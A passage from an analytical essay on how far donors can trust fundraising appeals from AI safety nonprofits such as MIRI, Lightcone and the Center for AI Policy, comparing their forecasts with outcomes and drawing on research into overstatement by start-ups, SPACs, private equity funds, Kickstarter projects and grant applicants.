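The warning was honest, and it also meant that nothing Lightcone did could count as breaking a promise. Donors were paying for the team's judgement about what to do next, and the list was useful mainly as an example of that judgement. The work Lightcone was proudest of a year later barely featured in the list. In 2024 Habryka mentioned a new collaboration with the AI Futures team in a parenthesis about designing websites. Lightcone made the website for that team's scenario, *AI 2027*, which came out the following April and drew more than 9 million views.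 Habryka credited Lightcone with about 30% of the scenario's impact, and noted in a footnote that the AI Futures team's estimate was closer to 15%.

MIRI made firmer promises about what it would publish, but kept them less well than its first hiring goal. In the 2017 appeal, it said it would soon give more detail on its view of the strategic landscape, and that it planned to explain what would make an AI project "strategically adequate", meaning roughly that its leaders are trustworthy, its secrets are safe and alignment is a high priority. MIRI did publish a short follow-up, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the fuller explanation had not appeared, even in the 2018 research update. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published four and a half years after the appeal, is a 2017 draft on the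 subject that MIRI's staff had repeatedly tried to revise without ever being happy with the result. MIRI had already done much of the thinking, so the delay came from reluctance to publish an imperfect text.

In its 2018 appeal, MIRI singled out a forthcoming paper by Soares about how an AI system can trust the successors it builds. MIRI did not list the paper among its major publications in the December 2019 appeal or mention it in the 2020 strategy update. Donors never learned whether Soares had dropped it, found a mistake or decided to keep it private.

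MIRI expected to run ten recruitment workshops in 2020, up from eight the year before, and called them the best way it knew to bring talented people into the field. Its update at the end of 2020 described the move to rural areas and the new working arrangements at length, but did not say how many workshops it had held. The pandemic was a good reason to cancel events, but reporting any cancellations would have helped donors who had given partly to pay for the workshops.

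Reports can also be late. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI apologised for the review's delay and said it planned to publish the next one in the first quarter of 2019. It published that review on 31 May, two months after the quarter ended. The delay was small, but donors waiting to see how their gifts had been used got the review later than MIRI had told them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale, was more open about a delay. It had planned to reassess, by the end of 2020, its guidelines on how to communicate pessimistic views about the long-term future. CLR (2021) told readers that it had moved the work into 2021 and had been unable to give it as many resources as it wanted. It had also extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which housed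 this research in its earlier years, had reviewed 2018 and set out its plans for 2019 in the same post, a format that makes a missing project easier to spot. The post also had sections on mistakes and on when it made sense to donate.

### How far a few cases can take us

Most of this comparison covers MIRI and Lightcone because they are the only organisations here with several years of detailed forecasts and results. An organisation that misses its goals badly may stop publishing figures or close, so those that keep reporting are probably more candid than average, and perhaps better run. MIRI and Lightcone also have close ties. Both are based in Berkeley, appeal to many of the same donors, and worked together on the launch of a MIRI book in 2025.

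MIRI's cost forecasts for 2018 to 2020 and Lighthaven's for 2024 and 2025 were all too low. If the five forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, this would happen one time in 32. But they are not independent, because a single surge of donations pushed up MIRI's spending in at least two of the years, and both organisations were growing quickly. Shrinking organisations might forecast costs that are too high.

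These cases show that appeals don't always inflate what an organisation will do, since Lighthaven earned more than Habryka forecast in both years. They also show that a precise number from an organisation with a good record can be badly wrong, as MIRI's second hiring goal was. They can't be used to estimate how many alignment nonprofits meet their plans.

Several forecasts can be checked at the end of 2026. Habryka expected Lighthaven to earn $100,000 to $200,000 more in 2026 than in 2025, even though a training programme for AI safety researchers that had brought in about $1.2 million was moving to its own space. If costs stay at $3.6 million, Lighthaven would still fall short of covering them by $200,000 to $300,000. It would therefore be some way from subsidising Lightcone's other work, which Habryka had hoped in 2024 it would eventually do.

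Forethought's forecast that its money would last until mid-December 2026 will be harder to check. If Forethought is still operating in January 2027, that may be because donors responded to the appeal or because the money lasted longer than expected. Readers could tell which happened only from its accounts for the year, with income and spending listed separately.

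## What changes when an appeal rests on alarm or a threat of closure?

An organisation usually gains if donors think well of its research, but it may also gain if they think its finances are worse than they are. Pessimism in an appeal can therefore be as self-serving as optimism. Some appeals are very pessimistic, either about the danger from AI or about whether the organisation will survive the month.

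### Alarm about AI, hope about the work

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It also thought its new policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Its hopes for this work had still risen over the previous year, partly because its own public outreach had gone better than expected.

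The value of a gift depends on both the size of the danger and how much the gift reduces it. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. A $1 million donation saves 8,000 lives on average if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by one in a million, but only eight if it lowers the chance by one in a billion. Alarm about AI may convince a donor that 8 billion lives are at stake, but it doesn't help the donor judge which of those reductions is closer to the truth. It is also an equally good reason to support any other organisation working on the same danger.

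Most of the case for a particular organisation therefore rests on evidence that its own approach works, and two appeals from 2025 show how hard that evidence is to use. In May, Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, reported that congressional staff met talk of a pause on superintelligence research with blank stares but listened with interest to CAIP's own proposal for mandatory safety audits. In December, MIRI, which wants an international halt, reported that its conversations with policymakers were "meaningfully more productive" than a year before. Both reports may be accurate, since MIRI's book on the subject came out between them. But each organisation was asking for money when it reported that its own message worked.

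### What MIRI claimed for 2025 and expected of 2026

MIRI's 2024 year-end post mostly described work in progress. A year later, MIRI could point to a finished book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The table lists the 2025 appeal's main claims about MIRI's communications and policy work.

| Claim or expectation | How a donor could check it |
|---|---|
| The book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list | From the published list |
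| Interviews with the authors drew millions of views | From view counts, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind |
| People are much more aware of the danger and take it more seriously | From repeated surveys; MIRI relied on news coverage and its staff's own conversations |
| Members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking | Only if they say so publicly, since MIRI named none |
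| The communications team of about seven will grow in 2026, by one or two people or "many more" | From staff lists, though almost any growth would fit |
| MIRI will produce less new content and give more help to others who raise the alarm | Partly, from what MIRI publishes |
| The governance team will turn broad ideas into detailed proposals that politicians can use | From published proposals and whether anyone adopts them |
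| Spending will be about $8 million, and could exceed $10 million | From the accounts |

MIRI was careful about its most important claims. It thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, and it did not know how much action warmer conversations with policymakers would lead to. It also reported that journalists' reactions were often polarised and that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

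MIRI's claim about awareness is the weakest. The friends and strangers who talk to its staff are an unusual sample, and people had other reasons to worry about AI in 2025, including developments in AI itself. MIRI was looking for someone to measure which of its messages worked, which suggests that it did not yet have good measurements. It also gave no date by which governments should have responded.

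MIRI has since acted on some of its plans. AI StopWatch, the news channel it launched in 2026, fits its plan to spend more time responding to events, but fits less well with its plan to produce less new content. MIRI also published a memo collecting Chinese government statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. A donor can count such outputs within a year, but they are only a small step toward the halt MIRI wants.

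### A reader asks for a list

When MIRI posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The reader suggested that for any projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least report how many hours they took and whether they were still running.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had no complete list less because of secrecy than because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one at length. The employee said donors who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should therefore send less of their money to MIRI.

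The employee had a reasonable argument. Suppose an organisation runs ten projects that each cost $1 million and have a 10% chance of doing $20 million worth of good. On average they do twice as much good as they cost, but there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. A donor who insisted on predictable results would reject every one of them. A run of failures is also weak evidence against such an organisation, so a bad one can more easily go unnoticed.

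The reader was not satisfied, and pointed out that other nonprofits change their projects often and still answer questions about which projects succeeded and which failures were reasonable bets. The employee, now giving a personal opinion, counted agent foundations and the book as clear successes. The large research push that MIRI later gave up had produced essentially nothing, but the employee thought it had been the right bet. The employee also believed that MIRI's staff were well calibrated, meaning that projects they gave a 30% chance succeeded about 30% of the time.

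Calibration would be a very good answer if donors could see it. To show it, MIRI would need to publish its estimates before each project and the results afterward, as it once did for its public research. Without those numbers, a donor can't tell a good bet that failed from a bad one.

Critics in the thread also made mistakes. One wrote that Yudkowsky had expected symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules, to beat deep learning as late as 2015 or 2016. Another reader pointed to a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky dismissed the usual kind of symbolic AI, and the critic later added a note calling their own recollections unreliable.

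### How well did $6 million describe the need?

When MIRI cancelled its 2024 fundraiser, it expected to end that year with $16 million, more than planned because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million, just above its forecast of $6.5 million to $7 million, and expected to end the year with $10 million. The $16 million it wanted in December 2025 was what it had held a year earlier. An organisation that tries to keep two years of reserves will face a gap like this after any year in which it raises little, even if nothing has gone wrong.

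MIRI's choice of a two-year reserve doesn't seem to have inflated its request, because its older method would have given a similar target. In 2018 MIRI tried to raise enough each year to pay for the next year's ordinary budget. For 2026 that would have meant up to $8 million, less whatever it had already received in 2025.

MIRI's target was the amount it wanted to hold, and it could have stayed open with much less. The drive raised $3.4 million, including the match, which left MIRI with about $13.4 million, or 20 months of planned spending. The shortfall would have meant more staff time spent on fundraising and probably fewer hires. MIRI was open about this and did not threaten to close.

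The two large gifts that followed, of $2.9 million and $10 million, brought the total to $16.3 million, nearly three times the target. MIRI reported that it had "roughly tripled" its reserves. Adding the published sums to the expected $10 million in reserves gives $26.3 million, about 2.6 times as much, before any spending in 2026, though MIRI may have had other income. At $8 million a year, $26.3 million would last more than three years.

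About 350 donors gave the $1.8 million in the original drive, or 11% of the $16.3 million, and the two later donors gave 79%. By amount given, small donors were not the most important audience.

However, they had more influence than their share suggests. Their gifts brought in the SFF's matching funds, and MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to claim the full match. That count also left MIRI about $2.8 million short of its target, close to what the anonymous donor then gave, so the public target probably influenced at least one large gift. MIRI also used the drive to find out whether anyone would pay for its new strategy. The results were encouraging, since 195 of the donors were new and gave 38% of the money.

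### Thirty days to save the Center for AI Policy

CAIP needed money far more urgently. Green-Lowe told readers in May 2025 that the organization would have to shut down unless it raised more within 30 days. It had about $150,000 in reserves and spent at least $133,000 a month, so its money would last about five weeks.

A donor can check a claim like this immediately, because an organisation can document its reserves and monthly costs with a bank statement and its payroll, whereas claims of research progress may take years to judge. Green-Lowe also listed five possible sources of money and the obstacle to each, including a grant that would probably not arrive until the autumn. Even if all five paid close to the most he could reasonably hope for, they would barely cover the year.

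The minimum budget was easier to question. Green-Lowe put it at $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, and argued that cutting any important role would hurt CAIP's credibility with Congress. But by his own account, CAIP had achieved its results with an average of about six full-time staff, who would cost roughly $960,000 a year at the same cost per person. He answered that CAIP had tried doing without some of the roles and that congressional offices had noticed.

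Those results included 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 media appearances. Three offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break Washington's confidentiality rules. CAIP was also the only listed supporter of a bill to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe did not promise that Congress would act by any date. The aim was to have a plan and political contacts ready for when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress want to act.

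His boldest claim was that CAIP had helped turn media coverage of AI safety groups from suspicion to support, so that journalists now portrayed them as heroes. A commenter who worked in government relations thought highly of CAIP's team but wondered whether hostile coverage of these groups and their funders had scared donors off.

After CAIP closed, a former staff member wrote an account that repeats many of the same achievements, including the claim about the media, but conceded that nobody really knows what effect CAIP had. The former staff member also wrote that CAIP probably hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable roles and lacked a clear direction. In the appeal, Green-Lowe had described a relatively effective team that had made excellent progress. The appeal was clearly more optimistic, though the difference may come partly from hindsight or from one person being more critical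 than the other.

### What did the other funders know?

An organisation that claims excellent results but has no money must explain why the usual funders of such work have stopped paying for it. Green-Lowe named eight funders that had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy and MIRI. He said none had offered a specific criticism, and that CAIP's reputation had "quietly plummeted" since 2024, when donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call.

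One commenter warned that CAIP was a risky choice for small donors because professional funders had declined to support it. Such funders often have private information and little reason to publish criticism, so the groups that appeal to the public may be the ones that informed people have rejected. The commenter would give only with a special reason, such as knowing why the funders had declined and disagreeing with them.

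Green-Lowe replied that he wished he knew their reasons. If a funder had told him that CAIP had offended people or that its proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted that the money was better spent elsewhere. He added that a co-founder had left in spring 2024, less than a year after starting CAIP, partly because political change had turned out to be harder than expected. He called this an important but not decisive reason against donating. The appeal had mentioned only that much of the original team of volunteers had moved on, and readers learned about the co-founder's departure because someone asked a question.

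Eight refusals should count for more if the funders judged separately. Suppose a funder turns down 70% of good organisations and 90% of weak ones, and a donor initially thinks CAIP is equally likely to be either. After eight independent refusals, the chance that it is good falls to 12%. If seven of the funders copied the eighth, the refusals count as only one, and the chance is still 44%. In a later discussion on the same forum, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, one commenter suspected that this kind of copying had hurt CAIP. Another understood that several funders willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP and declined for their own reasons. Neither gave evidence that outsiders could check.

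Another reader complained that CAIP's achievements were hard to verify and that it had hardly posted on the forum before asking for $1.6 million. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP published a weekly newsletter, held public events, and would gladly have taken donors along to its meetings. He conceded that CAIP, which had turned to the public only as a last resort, might have been wise to post earlier.

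Some readers did give, including one who donated $10,000 after thinking about it overnight, enough to fund a little over two days of CAIP's work. That donor worried that the money would achieve nothing if CAIP closed anyway, and another reader was unwilling to give without knowing that others would too. CAIP pointed them to Manifund, a website that releases donations only if a project reaches its minimum. But CAIP's minimum was $50,000, which would cover 11 days of its costs, so reaching it would not show that CAIP was going to survive.

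The Center for AI Policy had also shown signs of trouble in its previous Manifund campaign, for its work in 2025, when it was $20,000 short of its minimum with eleven days to go.

### What happened after the deadlines

CAIP did shut down, so its warning was genuine. Other organisations have given similar warnings and survived. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers through weekend events and longer programmes, sought $954,800 in 21 days in 2025, enough to fund it for about a year, and said it might have to disband its team. The campaign closed at $619,921, enough for roughly eight months, according to *Apart Research* (2026) on Longterm Wiki, an automatically checked reference site. Apart Research later described itself as operating at capacity and asked for gifts of $1,000 to $12,500 to take on more people. It had told donors that it could scale the budget down, so it did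 not need the full target to survive.

Both CAIP and Apart had been too optimistic about money. CAIP reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, four months before its appeal, because raising funds had been so easy the year before. Apart said it had relied too much on past grants to predict future ones. It had been confident that one fund would renew its support. That fund rated its application highly but, by Apart's account, was too short of money to support it. A funder may therefore turn down a good applicant because of its own finances.

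AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers join research projects, has warned of closure at least twice. During its ninth edition, it announced that it would not run a tenth without funding. It had offers of $7,000, which would lapse unless another $21,000 came in. The organisers asked Manifund for a two-week extension and, according to a comment on a later campaign for the camp, ended up with about $60,000. The next winter, the camp had raised $6,000 of a $15,000 minimum due on 1 February, and the organisers thought there was a good chance they would move on to other work. The camp has since raised money for a twelfth edition.

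Each of these warnings was conditional on money that then arrived, so they were not false alarms. They do suggest that the deadline was more flexible than the amount needed. A better test of such a threat is whether an organisation carries on after missing the minimum it said it needed. Donors should also check what the full budget covers. One of the camp's organisers agreed that payments to participants made up 76% of the fully funded budget but provided not much more than 20% of the value, and ranked them last in priority.

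The camp's survival doesn't show that such threats are usually empty. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning specialists to safety research, announced in 2025 that it was closing after applying to every major funder in its field. It had held calls with 311 specialists, 78% of whom said the first call had sped up their involvement.

An organisation can also ask for money without any threat. At the end of 2025, ALTER (2025), a small nonprofit working in Israel, asked for donations to unlock matching funds from the SFF and told readers its basic work was already funded through most of 2026. Donors knew they were paying for extra work and could decide whether they wanted it.

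## How much do fundraisers overstate in other fields?

MIRI, Lightcone and a few smaller groups have published too few forecasts to show how much alignment nonprofits usually overstate. Researchers have gathered far more evidence on other fundraisers, including companies selling shares, inventors on crowdfunding sites, scientists applying for grants and ordinary charities. Some researchers compare what fundraisers publish while raising money with what they publish at other times, and others compare forecasts with results.

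### Companies selling shares

A company listed on a stock exchange can raise money by selling more shares, and it raises more if its share price is high. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) tracked what companies disclosed around such sales and what happened to their share prices. No other study comes closer to comparing a nonprofit's appeals with its other posts. The study covered only 41 small industrial firms in 1992, according to *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013).

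The companies published much more starting six months before the share sale, especially the kinds of information they had the most discretion over. The increase tended to be largest where existing shareholders were selling too. Companies did not issue more forecasts, but securities law expressly discouraged them before a sale, so this is weak evidence of restraint.

Companies that kept disclosing information at a steady rate before selling shares saw their share price rise, then dip only slightly when they announced the sale. Companies that sharply increased their disclosure also saw a rise, but then a much larger fall, and their shares kept doing badly afterward. Investors apparently corrected for the publicity once they knew the company wanted money, but not by enough. The evidence is indirect because the companies chose how much to publish, and those with weaker prospects may have had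 more reason to seek attention.

A better test became possible in 2005, when US regulators relaxed the rules that had kept companies quiet before a share sale. Shroff and colleagues compared the 90 days before each sale with neighbouring periods and with similar companies that were not selling shares. After the change, companies issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases before a sale, which brought them back to their normal rate. A larger share of the news was good. But returns over the next 18 months were no worse for companies with more good news. They should have been worse if the news had been hype.

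Shroff and colleagues warn that their test could easily have missed a real effect, and three of their four estimates pointed weakly toward hype. They also suggest that companies tend to raise money when they have good news (timing selection). In separate work, they found hype before a 2002 law tightened US companies' reporting duties, but none afterward.

No regulator checks what an alignment nonprofit publishes about its research, so it is more like a company before 2002. Its readers are better protected in one respect, because they know from the first line that an appeal asks for money, while investors in 1992 often read the good news before they learned of the sale. A hopeful post published shortly before a fundraising drive, such as MIRI's research update of November 2018, is closer to what those investors read.

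### Private equity funds between fundraisers

A private equity fund buys companies or stakes in them and sells them years later. Its managers usually start raising their next fund while they still hold many of the current fund's investments, so they must rely partly on their own estimates of what those investments are worth. Research groups are in a similar position when they ask for another year's funding before anyone knows where the last year's work will lead.

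*How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* (Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke) examines 761 fund investments by CalPERS, a Californian pension fund. Over a fund's whole life, managers' valuations were about 35% below what investors eventually received. But managers inflated their valuations while raising their next fund, and the excess gradually disappeared after they had the money.

Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, examined 2,071 funds and found that some managers of weak funds raised their valuations while fundraising. Most of these managers failed to raise another fund, so investors seem to have noticed. Managers of the best funds probably understated their valuations. Brown and colleagues argue that a manager who will probably never raise another fund has little reputation to protect, while a successful manager does not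 want investors to mistake a later loss from bad luck for a sign of earlier exaggeration.

More recent work by the finance professor Niklas Hüther casts doubt on whether exaggeration explains the pattern. Hüther studied 121 US buyout funds, according to Institutional Investor's *Private Equity Managers Are More Honest Than You Think*. The funds' total value peaked during fundraising, but he found no inflated performance in the individual deals. Managers may raise money when their companies are doing well. The same test for a nonprofit would compare its descriptions of a single project during and outside fundraising drives, rather than its overall tone.

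If Brown and colleagues are right, exaggeration should be most common among organisations close to failure, and expert funders should catch much of it. But in a survey that Brown and colleagues cite, investors spent an average of 16 to 26 days investigating each fund. Daniel Dewey spent a comparable 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, but someone giving $500 will not spend two weeks checking where the money goes.

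### What start-ups tell their investors

Venture capital investors buy stakes in young private companies and often ask them for a revenue forecast each year. Like an alignment nonprofit's expert funders, they know the company well, see its results and can decide whether to give it more money.

Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2021), in *The sandwich game*, obtained 320 one-year forecasts that 82 companies had given privately to one European investor. They measured bias as follows:

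bias = (forecast − result) / (forecast + result)

A score of zero means the forecast was exact, and a positive score means it was too optimistic. The average score was 0.10, which is what a company would get if it forecast $1.22 million and earned $1 million. That forecast is 22% too high, so a reader would have to cut it by 18% to get the right figure. About two-thirds of the forecasts were too high and one-third were too low.

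The formula limits the influence of extreme misses. When Collewaert and colleagues divided by the result alone, the average forecast was about seven times the result, because one company had forecast more than 1,400 times what it earned. An error of 22% was therefore fairly ordinary, and a few companies missed by far more.

In the year of the first investment, the average bias was 0.16, meaning a forecast was 38% too high and would need to be cut by 28% to match the actual result. Some of the extra optimism may come from wanting the money, but companies are also youngest that year and have less experience to forecast from. After allowing for age, size and other differences, Collewaert and colleagues found no more optimism in years when a company raised a new round of funding than in other years. They found the same in 148 forecasts given to a second investor. However, they counted companies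 that tried and failed to raise money as not having tried, which could hide an effect.

Companies led by a founder overstated revenue by about 15%, and those led by a hired chief executive by 27%. Founders may care more about keeping their investors' trust. This is some evidence against discounting founders' forecasts the most, though the comparison is with hired managers, not independent experts.

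Investors rated companies as riskier after an inflated forecast, and Collewaert and colleagues found no sign that inflating helped a company raise its next round. But investors also said they wanted ambitious plans, and one entrepreneur felt "almost forced to lie" because a modest forecast would bring no money. Alignment funders who reward bold research goals could create the same pressure without meaning to.

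Research progress is probably harder to forecast than next year's revenue. Sievers studied German start-ups with venture capital and found large overstatements in forecasts one to five years ahead, with smaller errors at companies whose assets were easier to verify. An alignment group has few such assets. A cut of 18% therefore looks low for a claim about research results, but it may be reasonable for a budget or a hiring plan.

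### Forecasts written for the public

Small donors have more in common with people who buy shares on the open market. A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, raises money on a stock exchange and then merges with a private company to take it public. For years, US law made it safer for companies to publish forecasts in these mergers than in an ordinary initial public offering.

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that 80% of the SPAC mergers in its sample came with at least one financial forecast, reaching nearly four years ahead on average. Where enough time had passed to check, companies had met only 35% of their revenue forecasts. Forecasters who were as likely to guess too high as too low would have met about half. MIRI met or beat 14 of its 20 scored forecasts, but it graded itself on a five-point scale, which makes exact hits easy.

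The record was worse for more distant forecasts. According to the appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, companies met 42% of 102 forecasts for the next year but only 21% of 39 forecasts for the year after. Most companies came fairly close to their one-year forecasts, with a median shortfall near zero as a share of the company's assets, but some missed by so much that the average shortfall was 13%.

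Blankespoor and colleagues also compared forecasts that nobody could check yet with what similar companies had achieved. The SPAC companies expected revenue to grow by an average of 116% a year, while companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way grew by 41%. A company with $100 million in revenue would reach $216 million after a year at the first rate and $141 million, or 35% less, at the second. Some SPAC companies may have had better prospects, so this comparison is less reliable than checking their forecasts against their own results.

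Most of these companies stopped publishing forecasts once they had the money. Only 38% gave any guidance in the year after the merger, and their forecasts covered just over seven months on average. MIRI, by contrast, kept its most precise forecasts out of its appeals.

Forecasts can help readers who know how to question them and mislead those who take them literally. Yuchi Yao describes a model of this in *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Among the model's 6,592 private companies, 115 weak ones completed a merger because investors with less expertise believed their forecasts, and those investors lost about $50 million per deal. Yao nevertheless estimated that a 2024 rule discouraging such forecasts would cost market participants more than it saved them, because better companies would also find it harder to raise money. Yao suggested requiring companies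 to state their key assumptions and what could go wrong. Because the losses are simulated, they are better evidence of how the harm could arise than of how large it was.

### Late and missing crowdfunding projects

Backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter pay in advance for a product that somebody plans to make. They have no clear legal right to receive it, so they are much like donors, except that they can easily tell whether the product has arrived.

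In *The dynamics of crowdfunding*, Mollick (2014) checked design and technology projects that had promised delivery before July 2012. Of the 381 with a clear outcome, 24.9% had delivered on time, about 40% had delivered late, and 33% had not yet delivered. Only 14 projects (3.6%) had plainly failed, by refunding their backers or no longer answering them. In a smaller sample of films, food projects and other categories, 23.4% delivered on time.

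Because Mollick stopped counting in July 2012, the final failure rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 35%. Using a later survey of 47,188 backers, Mollick's *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* estimated that about 9% of funded projects never delivered what they had promised, with a likely range of 5% to 14%. Most creators therefore did deliver, but later than they had predicted.

Projects that raised much more than they asked for took longer to deliver. One that raised ten times its goal was half as likely to deliver at any given time as one that only just reached its goal. When CNNMoney interviewed the people behind the 50 best-funded projects, they blamed manufacturing, shipping, safety certification and plans that grew with the money. These are ordinary problems and probably explain most of the delay, though the interviewees had a reason not to admit they had promised too much. By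 contrast, MIRI's hiring fell only slightly behind plan after its 2017 drive beat its top target.

Mollick did not compare these promises with what the same people expected when they weren't raising money, so the delays do not show that fundraising caused the optimism. The delays are still useful for judging a nonprofit's promise to publish a report or launch a website by a certain month. They are a poor guide to research, where the most important failures are results that turn out to be impossible or useless, because someone who sets out to make a product such as a watch already knows it can be made.

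### Promotional words in grant applications

Grant applications resemble alignment appeals more closely than Kickstarter pages do, because scientists write them for expert reviewers about results that do not exist yet. In 2022 the linguist Neil Millar and colleagues analysed more than 900,000 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They counted an adjective as promotional if a writer could remove it or replace it with a less subjective word without changing the meaning of the sentence. Between 1985 and 2020, 130 of 139 such adjectives became more common, by an average of more than 1,300%, according to Chemistry World.

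The percentage may make the change look larger than it is. If an adjective appears in one abstract in 10,000 and later in 14, its use has grown by 1,300%, but 9,986 abstracts still don't contain it. Millar and colleagues also looked only at successful applications, so their figures cannot show whether the words helped anyone win.

Researchers who compared successful and rejected grant applications found that promotional language can help win grants. Kellogg Insight's *A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* describes a study by Brian Uzzi and coauthors of 16,730 applications to the NIH and two other funders. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested the link in 11,535 applications to two of those funders, adjusting for differences between applicants. Uzzi coauthored both studies and the applications probably overlap,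 so neither study independently confirms the other.

A grant shows that reviewers liked a proposal before anyone did the research. Promotional words could be a sign of weak work if applicants use them to cover a thin idea, but they could equally be a sign of good work. Uzzi notes that an earlier, very small study found reviewers more likely to reject novel proposals, so an applicant with an unusual idea may need stronger words to get it accepted. Without knowing which effect is larger, a donor shouldn't lower an estimate just because an appeal calls its research "groundbreaking".

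Promotional writing may also spread beyond grant applications. Over the same 36 years, the use of promotional adjectives in journal abstracts rose closely with their use in NIH applications, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Scientists may be repeating in their papers the words that won them the grant. Or all scientific writing may have become more promotional, since any two trends that rise together for decades will look related. If the habit spreads, comparing an alignment group's appeals with its other posts will understate the effect of fundraising, because the other posts will contain some of the same language.

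### Charities that report no fundraising costs

Donors often prefer charities that spend little on fundraising, which gives charities a reason to report low costs. In 2000, 37% of US nonprofits that received at least $50,000 in private contributions reported no fundraising costs at all, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. So did more than 18% of those that raised $5 million or more. The researchers thought it implausible that so many could raise money without spending anything on fundraising.

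*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) found that inappropriate reporting explained at least some of the cases where charities reported zero fundraising costs. The 37% is an upper limit on the share of these charities that wrongly reported zero, since some may rely on volunteers or receive money without asking. It also leaves out charities that reported only some of their costs.

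Researchers can check how individual charities report telemarketing because some states collect separate reports on each campaign. If a charity's hired callers raise $100,000 and keep $60,000 as their fee, the charity should report $100,000 in donations and $60,000 in costs. Reporting only the $40,000 it received would hide the costs. *Misreporting Fundraising* compares the state reports with charities' federal tax filings and finds this error more often among charities that are smaller, have less accounting expertise or face less outside scrutiny.

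Most alignment nonprofits are small, so the result is a reason to read their accounts carefully, but it doesn't measure how much they exaggerate their research. Many of the errors may be honest mistakes by non-accountants, and an alignment group gains little from hiding fundraising costs if its donors care mainly about the work. The finding is more worrying as a sign of what happens when checking is weak. These charities misreported a number even though they file it with the government and somebody could compare it with another record. There is no such record for checking a claim that researchers feel less confused than they did a year ago.

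### Starting discounts

The table lists possible starting discounts based on these findings. "Measured" means researchers compared people's claims with what later happened in that field. "Suggestive" means researchers used an indirect comparison, disagree about the cause or studied something other than results. None of these studies covered alignment research, so even the measured figures come from other fields. The table omits percentages where the evidence gives only a direction, because any number would be a guess.

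| Claim | Source | Size of the effect | Starting discount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's revenue, told to an existing investor | Collewaert and colleagues | About 22% too high | 18% | Measured |
| The same, in the year of the first investment | Collewaert and colleagues | About 38% too high | 28% | Measured |
| The same, in years with a new funding round | Collewaert and colleagues | No clear difference from other years | Nothing extra | Measured, but could miss an effect |
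| Revenue forecasts in SPAC mergers | Blankespoor and colleagues | 35% met | Give the forecast about a one-in-three chance | Measured |
| Revenue growth in SPAC mergers | Blankespoor and colleagues | 116% a year forecast; 41% achieved by other newly listed companies | 35% off next year's revenue | Suggestive |
| Delivery dates on Kickstarter | Mollick | 25% on time | Give the date a one-in-four chance | Measured |
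| Delivery at all on Kickstarter | Mollick | About 9% never delivered | 9%, with a range of 5% to 14% | Measured, from a survey of backers |
| News before a share sale | Lang and Lundholm | More disclosure, then poor returns where it rose sharply | Direction only | Suggestive |
| Fund valuations while raising the next fund | Jenkinson and colleagues | Inflated, then gradually reversed; others dispute the cause | Direction only | Suggestive |
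| Promotional adjectives in grant applications | Chemistry World | Up by more than 1,300% on average over 35 years | None | Suggestive |
| Charities' fundraising costs | The NonProfit Times | 37% reported none | None for research claims | Suggestive |

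## How much should a donor discount a claim?

Discounting every claim by the same percentage can't correct all three possible problems with fundraising appeals. Claims may be too high on average, they may be unreliable in both directions, and the record of past claims may leave out the groups that failed. Similarly, an investor who cuts every start-up's revenue forecast by 18% corrects for the usual excess, but will still be wrong about most companies, because some beat their forecasts and others miss by half.

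### Bias, noise and missing appeals

One formula handles the bias and the unreliability:

estimate = m + k(c − b − m)

Here c is the claim, such as the number of papers a group expects to publish next year. The expected bias, b, is how much too high such claims usually are, which is the average forecast error with the sign reversed. It is negative for costs that organisations tend to underestimate. The base rate, m, is what comparable groups have achieved on average. The weight, k, depends on how reliable the claim is after the donor subtracts the bias. It runs from 0, where the donor ignores the claim and uses the base rate, to 1, where the donor fully believes the corrected claim.

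Suppose a group expects to publish 12 papers in a year. Similar groups usually claim 3 too many and publish 5 a year on average. Subtracting 3 from the claim gives 9. If the donor gives this corrected claim and the average equal weight, the estimate is 7 papers.

The donor also needs to know which groups the average of 5 covers. If it covers only groups that were still running appeals at the end of the year, it leaves out those that closed. For example, if one group in five closed without publishing anything, the true average was 4, and the estimate falls to 6.5.

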